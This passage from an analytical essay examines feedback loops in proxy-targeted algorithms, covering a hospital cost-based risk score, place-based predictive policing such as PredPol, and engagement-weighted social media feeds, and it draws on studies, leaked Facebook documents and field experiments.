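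The programme could even weaken the loop. If extra nursing keeps a patient out of hospital, it may lower that patient's later costs and score, and free the place for someone else. If the programme mostly adds appointments and help at home, the score may rise. Tests by Obermeyer and colleagues ruled out a large effect of the programme on patients' measured health within the year, but they do not show what happens to costs in later years.

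There is also a limit on how far such a loop could go. A patient can hold only one place, so even a self-reinforcing score could not pile up resources on one person as the budget rule did on activity X. It could keep the same people enrolled, or slowly shift places between groups. A direct test would follow patients who started just above and just below the 97th percentile and see whether their scores drifted apart over several years. On present evidence, the score repeats its error every year, but nobody has shown that the error grows. (Police patrols sent where past records point provide a clearer case of a loop through selective data.)

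### Doubts about diagnosis as a target

A patient who rarely sees a doctor has lower bills but also fewer diagnoses. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) illustrates this problem using a model that predicts whether a doctor has diagnosed a patient with diabetes, based on age, race and body mass index. The model's scores understated the risk of having diabetes, diagnosed or not, for every group, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. One likely reason is that Black patients visit primary care doctors less often than White patients with the same health characteristics.

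This objection also applies to the evidence against the cost score. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap is probably larger than the recorded one of 4.8 versus 3.8 conditions. The blood tests and blood pressure readings don't depend on a diagnosis, but the hospital has them only for patients it examined. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* adds that hospitals record diagnosis codes mainly for billing, so the codes can misclassify patients. It still considers a count of chronic diseases a natural alternative to cost when need matters most.

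A count of conditions is also crude because it gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as heart failure, and someone with five stable conditions may gain less from a nurse than someone with one that is out of control. Avoidable cost comes closer to what the programmes can prevent, but it still depends on which patients go to hospital. Obermeyer and colleagues accepted that no single measure captures health and planned to work with the manufacturer on a score combining several. These problems are good reasons to improve the health target, but not to return to total cost, which misses the same undiagnosed illness and also undercounts illness that doctors have diagnosed but treated less.

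Some developers have only cost data. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* revisits the care-management case and compares how well simple and complex models trained on future cost identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases. Leaving out some predictors improved both accuracy and equity. A predictor that reflects access to care can improve a forecast of spending but worsen the ranking of patients by illness.

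### Since 2019

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) re-examined the same three targets with a diagnostic method called AEquity. A racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the biased target and choose a better one. A hospital could therefore run such a check before it buys a score, if it has health records to compare with the costs.

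US regulation has mostly addressed the problem through a tool's inputs rather than what it predicts. A 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". This prohibition took effect on 1 May 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025). The rule's text, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (February 2026), also requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.

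The score in the study used age and sex, so that duty would have covered it, but a check for race among its inputs would have found nothing. The duty would not cover a tool with the same faulty target and no demographic inputs, though the general ban would. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, in which Obermeyer and colleagues advise organisations to look first at what an algorithm predicts. Including race may improve the prediction if the target is right, but excluding it does not remove the bias if the target is a biased proxy.

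Enforcement has become less certain. A score that never uses race but disadvantages Black patients is a typical case of *disparate impact*, in which a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another. In April 2025 President Trump asked federal agencies not to enforce rules against disparate impact, as The Jerusalem Post's *US Education Department removes key rules against discrimination* reports. The Department of Health and Human Services went further in 2026 and stopped using disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law on race and national origin in federally funded programmes, according to KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). It is unclear how much this will weaken the separate rule on decision tools.

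Hospitals are also about to lose a source of information about predictive tools. Since January 2025, makers of certified health record software have had to disclose 31 facts about any predictive tool they offer, including its intended use, its training data and how they validated it. A buyer could use these details to notice that a measure of "need" had been tested only against cost. In October 2026 the US health department finalised a rule that removes this duty (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). Most of the rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and some parts on 1 January 2027 (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). Epic, a large supplier of health records, has promised to keep publishing the information, but Yesil warns that smaller developers don't have to (*HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals*,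 2026).

There is little public evidence on how many care programmes still rank patients by predicted cost. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues reported only that they hoped to include the improved target in a future version of the manufacturer's product. Researchers still build cost models. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* (2024) studied patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. It tested its cost model for racial bias by comparing predicted with observed costs in each racial group, which is much the same test that the hospital's score had passed.

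Predicted spending also helps determine payments to insurers. Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, accounts for more than $450 billion of spending a year, and a risk-adjustment formula sets what each plan receives, according to Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025). If the formula understates the needs of a group that has received too little care, plans have less money and less reason to serve that group well.

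## Police patrols sent where past records point

Police forces have to decide where officers should patrol between emergency calls. In *place-based predictive policing*, software uses records of past incidents to list places to patrol on the next shift. The resource it directs is officers' time. Recorded incidents stand in for crime, much as cost stood in for need in the hospital programmes. The patrols then create some of the records that the software uses to make later lists.

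The best-known product, PredPol, grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and the University of California around 2010. It became the most widely used software of its kind in the United States, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, a think tank's overview of the evidence. PredPol divides a city into boxes about 500 feet across and borrows its method from earthquake forecasting. A burglary raises the predicted chance of another one in the same box, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks, and the effect fades with time:

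predicted rate in a box = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω × time since each past incident)

Here μ is the box's long-run rate, θ is the average number of further incidents that one incident sets off, and ω is how quickly that effect fades. The formula contains no information about residents or how an incident came to be recorded.

### Reported and discovered crimes

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, separate *reported* incidents, which residents bring to the police, from *discovered* incidents, which officers come across on patrol. A burgled household usually calls the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. Drug possession mostly goes on record when an officer finds it. The records a district can expect to add each day are therefore

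reported incidents + (share of patrols × rate of discovery on patrol).

In the crime records, only the incidents that officers discover on patrol depend on where the software last sent them. This data is selective because a district without patrols adds no discovered incidents, however much crime it has.

### Two districts with the same crime rate

Ensign and colleagues model the process with one officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball represents a recorded incident in district A, and each black ball represents one in district B.

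1. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour.
2. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.
3. The next morning the officer draws from the updated urn.

The share of red balls is both the estimate of district A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the patrol. The aim is for each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime. The model assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, an assumption that favors the software.

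Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in either district, but the urn starts with 60 red balls for A and 40 black balls for B, perhaps because police used to patrol A more. Over the next 1,000 days, the officer can expect to discover 60 crimes in 600 days in A and 40 crimes in 400 days in B. The urn then holds about 120 red balls and 80 black ones, so the amount of data has doubled but A's share is still 60%.

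The final share varies by chance from run to run. Ensign and colleagues use a known theorem about urns, under which this share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With 60 and 40 balls, the average final share is 60%, and 95% of runs end between about 50% and 69%. With 600 and 400, that range narrows to 57–63%, so a longer biased history makes the error harder to escape.

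If the officer tossed a coin to choose the district, 1,000 days would add about 50 balls of each colour. A's share would fall to 55% and keep falling toward 50%. The old records are equally biased in both versions, and the only difference is whether those records determine where new ones come from.

### Two districts with slightly different rates

Now suppose a patrol discovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B. B has 52.4% of the crime and should get the same share of patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of patrols instead tends to 100%, because each visit to B adds slightly more balls than a visit to A, and each extra ball brings more visits. Unlike the proxy that favoured activity X over activity Y, the software ranks the districts correctly, but it still badly misallocates the patrols.

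The theorem does not give the speed of the drift. Ignoring chance, when A's records have multiplied by *k*, B's have multiplied by *k*^1.1. From a start of 50 balls each, B reaches its proper share when the urn holds about 270 balls, which would take a single officer more than four years. The drift continues past that point, and B has 61% of the records by the time A's have grown a hundredfold.

Patrols concentrate in one area faster when the system forgets old records, because fewer of them dilute the new ones. PredPol trains on a limited window of recent incidents, so Ensign and colleagues also ran a version of their simulation in which each recorded incident had a 1% chance of being dropped each day. They used drug data from two areas of Oakland, California. The first had 609 past incidents and an estimated 3.69 new ones a day, and the second had 379 and an estimated 2.82. Based on those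 daily rates, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share rose to 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

### Discounting what patrols find

Their correction discounts each discovered incident by how likely a patrol was to be there. After a discovery, the officer draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the two colours differ. In the example with equal rates, the officer keeps 40% of the 60 discoveries in A and 60% of the 40 in B. Both come to 24, so the new records are even and gradually dilute the old bias. In general, if *p* is the chance of a patrol in A, the chances of adding a ball for each district are

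A: *p* × λ_A × (1 − *p*)  B: (1 − *p*) × λ_B × *p*

where λ is the rate of discovery. The two expressions differ only in λ, so new balls arrive in proportion to crime. This version throws away 52 of the 100 discoveries. A force could instead keep them all and divide each by the probability of a patrol, as survey statisticians do when some people are more likely than others to be in the sample.

Ensign and colleagues also applied the correction to PredPol's published algorithm, changing only its input data. They simulated a year of patrols 300 times. Without the correction, the patrol shares varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right level. With it, they still fluctuated a lot, but around that level.

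The correction requires a record of who found each incident and a known probability of patrol for each box. If a force always patrols only the top-ranked boxes, every other box has a probability of zero, and no weighting can account for incidents that patrols had no chance to find. The force would have to send some patrols to other boxes at random.

### How residents' reports dampen the loop

Residents of both districts report crimes every day, wherever the officer goes. If the system counts any of these reports, and residents of both districts report equally, the 60 to 40 head start eventually disappears. With rates of 10% and 11%, B's share of patrols settles where it equals B's share of new records, instead of rising to 100%. Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the following levels.

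| Weight of reported crimes in the data | B's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 52.4% |

Even a modest weight removes most of the excess, but some remains as long as discoveries count at all. The excess is larger when the districts differ more. With rates of 10% and 20% and equal weights, B gets 73% of patrols when it should get 67%. Ensign and colleagues point out that a forecast would be most useful when crime rates differ between districts.

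These figures are based on the assumption that residents report crime at its true rate. But US victims reported fewer than half of violent and property crimes in 2022, and reporting differs between demographic groups, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). If people in one district are more willing to call the police, more patrols will go there, even if the system corrects for patrol presence.

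### Drug crime in Oakland

The best-known evidence of the loop concerns drug crime, which officers mostly discover themselves. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared Oakland's police records of drug crime with an independent estimate of drug use. They made the estimate by applying rates of drug use from a 2011 national health survey to a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests in 2010 clustered around West Oakland and International Boulevard, two largely non-white and low-income areas that had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

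Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have flagged each part of the city. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar. In this first result, the algorithm reproduced a skew already in the records, without a feedback loop.

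Researchers tested for a feedback loop by assuming that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and adding the extra incidents to the algorithm's data. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and untargeted places grew, compared with a run without the extra incidents.

Critics questioned the drug-use estimates, which placed users at their homes. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that the feedback loop does not depend on the estimates, since extra discoveries would skew even records that began as representative. That is right about the mechanism, but the 20% increase in discoveries was an assumption, and Oakland police were not using the algorithm to direct patrols.

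### Arrests in Los Angeles

Police in three Los Angeles divisions tested an algorithm that chose where to patrol, in an experiment that ran between November 2011 and January 2013. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports it together with a trial in Kent, England. Each day, officers in Los Angeles received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. The map came from either the algorithm or a police analyst, chosen at random, and the officers did not know which. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

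In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared arrests on days when an algorithm chose the patrol boxes with arrests on days when analysts chose them. The ethnic make-up of arrests did not differ significantly across whole divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Total arrests in the divisions were unchanged or slightly lower on algorithm days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, but the algorithm's boxes also contained more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions, and in the third they were lower on algorithm days (8.5%, compared with 14.9% on analyst days).

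Brantingham and colleagues object that the Oakland simulation used the wrong kind of data. They write that most deployed systems forecast crimes that the public reports, such as burglary and robbery, so any loop would send more patrols to places where residents are asking for help. This is a strong objection to treating Oakland as typical, and it fits the urn model, in which reported crimes weaken the loop. But Brantingham and colleagues accept that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system uses arrests or crimes that officers pursue at their own discretion.

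The trial provides less evidence about the loop itself. The maps were chosen at random each day, so algorithm days and analyst days drew on the same growing stock of records, and a bias that built up over months would have affected both. The trial also compared the algorithm with analysts, who may have sent officers to much the same neighbourhoods. Brantingham and colleagues had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and they could not tell whether arrests were biased on both kinds of day. Brantingham and Mohler also co-wrote the 2015 trial paper, and the R Street Institute notes that several of its authors had a financial stake in PredPol.

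*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) compares places with and without patrols in a US jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019, the jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes used for its daytime maps, which moved the patrol boxes on the map. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes in the background, but officers no longer saw them. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers received before the change with similar boxes that they would have received afterward if the crime types had stayed the same.

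Being on the map reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes. Recorded traffic incidents seemed to rise, though the evidence was weaker. Racial disparities in arrests widened for serious violent crime, where arrests of white people fell, and for traffic incidents, where arrests of Black people appeared to rise.

Jabri concludes that whether the loop corrects or reinforces itself depends on which crimes the software predicts. The urn model leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent burglaries, a patrolled box produces fewer burglary records and drops down the ranking, so the loop corrects itself. If patrols mainly find offences that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, the box moves up the ranking. A force that maps both kinds of crime together may get either result.

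### Checks on accuracy

The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, noted that outsiders could seldom test the commercial products because the companies did not release their raw data. Its reporters found PredPol's predictions for 38 US jurisdictions on an unprotected server. The software had disproportionately sent officers to neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents. In the 11 places that shared arrest data, arrest rates in the flagged areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day.

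The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) tested predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, from February to December 2018. The software, since renamed Geolitica, produced 80 predictions a day. The Markup counted a prediction as correct if a crime of the right type occurred in the predicted area during a shift of just under 12 hours. Of 23,631 predictions for places that officers did not visit, fewer than 100 were correct. The success rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary.

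Those rates make the software look worse than it was. The city recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types, about one for every 70 predictions, so even a perfect forecaster making 80 predictions a day would have been wrong almost every time. The fairer measure is the share of crimes the software predicted, which was 34 of 336, or 10%. The Markup judged this slightly better than throwing darts at a map, and an officer who knew the town might have done as well.

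Plainfield could not have had a feedback loop. Officers entered the predicted boxes only 129 times, and officials said even those visits were coincidences because the force hardly used the software, for which it had paid $20,500 in the first year. The city's crime reports also did not record whether an officer or a resident had noticed each incident. A force that did follow the predictions would need that information to apply Ensign and colleagues' correction.

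There is little evidence that the forecasts reduce crime. A randomised trial by the research group RAND in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested a model built by the local police and found no meaningful drop in property crime. The R Street Institute cites a 2024 review that screened 161 studies of place-based prediction and found only six that met its strongest standard of evidence. In the Los Angeles trial, with an average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% when police used the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% when they used the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

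### Withdrawals, bans and new maps

Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, after the police department's inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime. That year Santa Cruz, the Californian city where PredPol began, became the first in the United States to ban predictive policing. PredPol's maker, Geolitica, was due to cease operations at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought the code that predicted crime, though it already owned another predictive policing product, HunchLab. In 2026 the R Street Institute judged that stand-alone products had largely receded and that prediction had moved into broader packages of police software, which are harder for outsiders to examine.

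The European Union's AI Act has banned some predictive policing since February 2025. The ban covers systems that forecast criminal behaviour by profiling individuals, so it does not apply to software that only ranks places.

Britain is expanding place-based prediction. At least 32 UK police forces have used it, according to Amnesty International UK's *Police forces ‘supercharging racism’ with crime predicting tech*, which calls for a ban. In August 2025 the government commissioned an AI-supported crime map of England and Wales, due to be fully operational by 2030. The map is meant to use data from police, councils and social services, including the behaviour of known offenders, according to the UK government's *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike*. The second phase began in April 2026 and will cover theft and anti-social behaviour as well as violence, according to Science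 & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026).

The Home Office has given 27 forces a tool that maps knife crime to within 0.1 square kilometres, along with £26 million for extra patrols, cameras and knife arches in those places, according to the UK government's *Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations*. The accompanying plan, the UK government's *Protecting Lives, Building Hope* (2026), links the new mapping to stop and search. Police usually learn about stabbings without a patrol, but they find many carried knives by searching people. If the map counts those finds in the same way as stabbings, places with more searches will show more knife crime and then get more searches. Recording the two separately would let the Home Office check whether this is happening.

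## Social media feeds ranked by predicted engagement

Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X hold far more posts than anyone could read, so software allocates users' attention by choosing which posts each person sees first. Users want posts that are worth their time, but no platform can record that directly. The software usually targets *engagement* as a proxy, which means recorded actions such as clicks, reactions, comments, shares and viewing time.

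A ranking error can grow in two ways. A platform sees people's reactions only to the posts it shows them, much as officers discover offences only where they patrol. Writers and publishers can also see which posts do well and make more like them. The patrol maps had no equivalent to this second effect.

### From candidate posts to a ranking

A ranked feed typically works in four steps.

1. Software gathers candidate posts, from accounts the user follows and often from others.
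2. A model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this user is to take each of several actions on each post.
3. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results.
4. The feed shows the posts in order of their totals.

score of a post = Σ (weight of an action × probability of that action)

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of action, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. Although the predictions are a technical matter, the weights assigned to them are a policy because they determine how many likes a reply is worth.

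Internal Facebook documents revealed one set of weights. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, by the Wall Street Journal reporters Hagey and Horwitz, reports that the company adopted a point system in 2018 that gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or a reshare with text. The system also applied multipliers based on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

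Suppose the feed has to rank two posts for one user. Post A explains how to insulate a flat, and post B insults cyclists. The probabilities below are invented, and the example ignores the multipliers.

| Action | Weight | A: probability | A: points | B: probability | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 40% | 0.40 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 4% | 0.20 | 10% | 0.50 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 2% | 0.10 | 3% | 0.15 |
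| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 6% | 1.80 |
| Total | | | 1.00 | | 2.50 |

If only likes counted, A would lead by eight to one. With the 2018 weights, B ranks first, even if every prediction is exactly right and most of the comments criticize the author. B would still win by 2.00 to 1.00 if all its emoji reactions were angry faces and the company set the weight of anger to zero. For A to rank first, the weight of a comment would also have to fall from 30 to below 10.

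### Why Facebook changed its target

Facebook introduced the 2018 weights to try to fix a bad proxy. That January, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told product managers to focus on helping people interact with friends and family instead of on relevant content. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and warned that time spent on the site would probably fall. The company called its new measure *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI.

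Internal memos gave a second reason, which was that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and people were writing fewer posts of their own. Staff feared that users would eventually leave, and the company depended on selling their attention to advertisers. Facebook's data scientists never worked out why the numbers had dropped.

By some measures the change worked. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but tests in August 2018 showed that comments were declining more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. According to one memo, users found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many felt their feeds had got worse. The researchers blamed the weight given to comments and reshares. They found misinformation, "toxicity" and violent content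 unusually common among reshared posts.

Facebook also counted each emoji reaction, including the angry one, as five likes, because choosing an emoji takes an extra step and so seemed to show that a post had made a stronger impression, according to the journalism site Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a Washington Post investigation. One employee asked whether the weighting would fill the feed with controversy. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

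A Facebook employee's presentation from May 2018 describes a slower effect of ranking in general. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published it in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, along with other documents that former product manager Frances Haugen had given to Congress. The employee accepted that people preferred ranked feeds to chronological ones, and that use dropped at once wherever Facebook turned ranking off. But the employee argued that good ranking hides the dull posts of casual acquaintances, so users lose nothing by adding them as "friends". Users then collect hundreds of these friends and share fewer personal things. If that is right, ranking produces some of the clutter that makes ranking necessary. Colleagues disagreed in the comments, and the presentation relies more on argument than on measurement.

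### How publishers and parties responded

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking favoured divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Posts about animals and self-care struggled. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

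Political parties described the same pressure. In an internal report of April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and attributed the change to the algorithm. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had shifted their policies toward what did well on Facebook.

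Most of this evidence is testimony from people with something to gain. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, and the Polish figure is one team's guess about its own work. The security firm Constella Intelligence measured a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but it did so over the 15 months after the Catalan clashes of autumn 2017, which could explain the rise on their own. The new formula also didn't suit every partisan outlet, as the right-wing site Breitbart lost 46% of its traffic in the first half of 2018. Still, the parties had little reason to volunteer that they had become nastier, and their accounts agree across several countries. The supply response was probably real, though nobody has measured its size.

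Facebook spokesman Andy Stone answered that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. That is true of the United States, but staff had made a narrower claim in their memos, about how the formula affected posts.

### The metric as judge of its own repair

Part of the formula, known as "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. In the two-post example, suppose each reshare reaches 100 people who behave like the first user, and the system counts one further step. Post A gains 0.02 × 100 × 1.00 = 2 points and post B gains 0.03 × 100 × 2.50 = 7.5, so the scores become 3 and 10, and B's lead grows from 1.5 points to 7.

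Early tests showed that weakening this component for posts about civic matters and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed going further. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." But if the formula was producing too many quarrelsome comments, a successful fix would remove some of them and so lower MSI, the metric used to judge it.

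Facebook also tried demotion, which meant cutting the scores of posts that its systems judged harmful. But Nieman Lab notes that a few posts had scores as high as a billion, so they could still reach the top of the feed after their scores were cut in half.

Facebook eventually set the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, but were just as active. The weight had therefore done damage without adding the engagement that was supposed to justify it. This may not apply to the weights on comments and reshares, which were the larger part of the formula and which Zuckerberg was more reluctant to change. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content.

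### What people click and what they say they want

The Facebook documents don't show whether users simply like angry posts. Milli and colleagues tested this on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each user. They also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

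The table shows the effect of ranking in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much ratings normally vary. By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Rating | Ranked tweets compared with newest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
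| Reader's feelings about the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform when their feed was ranked by engagement. Yet users said they only slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets to the newest ones overall, and for political tweets they preferred the newest.

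Milli and colleagues simulated ranking by stated preference instead of engagement, re-sorting each person's roughly twenty tweets according to their answers. The new list was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. Attacks on those opponents stayed about as common. Stated preferences are a proxy too, and here they left out the value of hearing from the other side. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of the problem. The simulations used a very small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement ranking had already picked, so they are weak evidence of what a platform could do with millions of posts.

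The audit may also understate the effect of ranking. The newest-first list came from accounts that people followed, some of which they had found through the ranked feed. If users had adapted to Twitter's algorithm as the Polish party did to Facebook's, the newest tweets were already angrier than they would have been without ranking.

### Turning the algorithm off, and on

An angry tweet can make people feel worse about the other party for a minute without changing their politics. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, ran large experiments on Facebook and Instagram to look for lasting effects. One replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. Those users saw quite different political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarisation. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*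 (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists three companion experiments, which reduced reshares, ranked like-minded sources lower or removed political adverts. None of them changed attitudes either.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suspected that turning an algorithm off might not have the opposite effect of turning it on. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. About 76% of the participants had been using the ranked feed, the default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned people from both groups to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

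| Outcome (change in percentage points) | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every change in the "on" column is statistically significant, and none in the "off" column is. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how warmly they felt toward each party.

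The last row suggests why the effects did not reverse. The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations, and it favoured conservative posts over liberal ones. People who had the algorithm switched on began to follow conservative activists, which added those activists' posts to what a chronological feed would show. Gauthier and colleagues found that, at the end of the study, posts by conservative accounts would have been 60% more common in these users' chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

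That estimate comes from the few hundred participants who ran a browser extension, and the researchers call this part of the evidence suggestive. People who had chosen a chronological feed may also differ from everyone else in ways that age, education and the other recorded traits do not capture. For instance, they may react more strongly to anything new.

### How far the findings agree

The results from Meta and X conflict less than they seem to. Nearly everyone in the Meta experiments had used a ranked feed for years, and it had influenced which friends and pages they added. X users in the same position did not change their views either. Views changed only among people new to the algorithm, a group that the Meta experiments did not isolate.

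Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Most adults' party loyalty and dislike of the other party are long settled, and seven weeks is a short time in which to change them. Opinions about a current investigation or a foreign president have had less time to become fixed.

All of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same, so publishers and parties had no reason to write differently. The treated and untreated users drew on one pool of posts, which the ranking had already shaped, just as both kinds of day in the Los Angeles patrol trial drew on one stock of records. If engagement ranking does harm mainly by making politicians' posts more aggressive for all users, an experiment of this kind would not detect it, as Milli and colleagues point out about the Meta study. A null result therefore neither rules out nor supports such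 a change in what politicians post.

The X experiment shows that a feed algorithm can shift opinions, but not that weighting clicks and comments caused the shift. Posts in the ranked feed had far more likes (13,212 on average, against 2,781), which is what ranking by engagement should produce. But Gauthier and colleagues say the effects may depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, Elon Musk. An earlier study found a tilt toward right-wing content in Twitter's algorithm before he bought it, which suggests that he is not the whole explanation. A different platform might push its users leftward or have no effect on their opinions.

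### Changing the target for six months

Few researchers have been able to test a different ranking target on real platforms. Stray and colleagues tested alternatives without the companies' help, using a browser extension that altered the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X on people's computers. From September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the US presidential election, they randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers.

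- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts that a language classifier scored highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones that broke the usual image of Democrats or Republicans.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced them with posts that a language model expected both sides to find valuable.
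- *Add News* inserted reports from 95 credible news sources of varied politics, on topics that matched the user's interests.

Across all five, an index of hostility between party supporters fell by 0.027 SD. On a 0-to-100 scale, the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own side and toward the other narrowed by 1.5 points. That is tiny for any one person, but it equals about two and a half years of growth in the US gap, which has been widening by about 0.6 points a year. *Add News* and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* had the clearest effects, at 0.044 and 0.042 SD.

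Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that one can't assume every platform has already reached the point where any added social benefit must reduce its business. Facebook's anger weight is another example. In the four-attribute model of the feed, this would count as slack in the budget.

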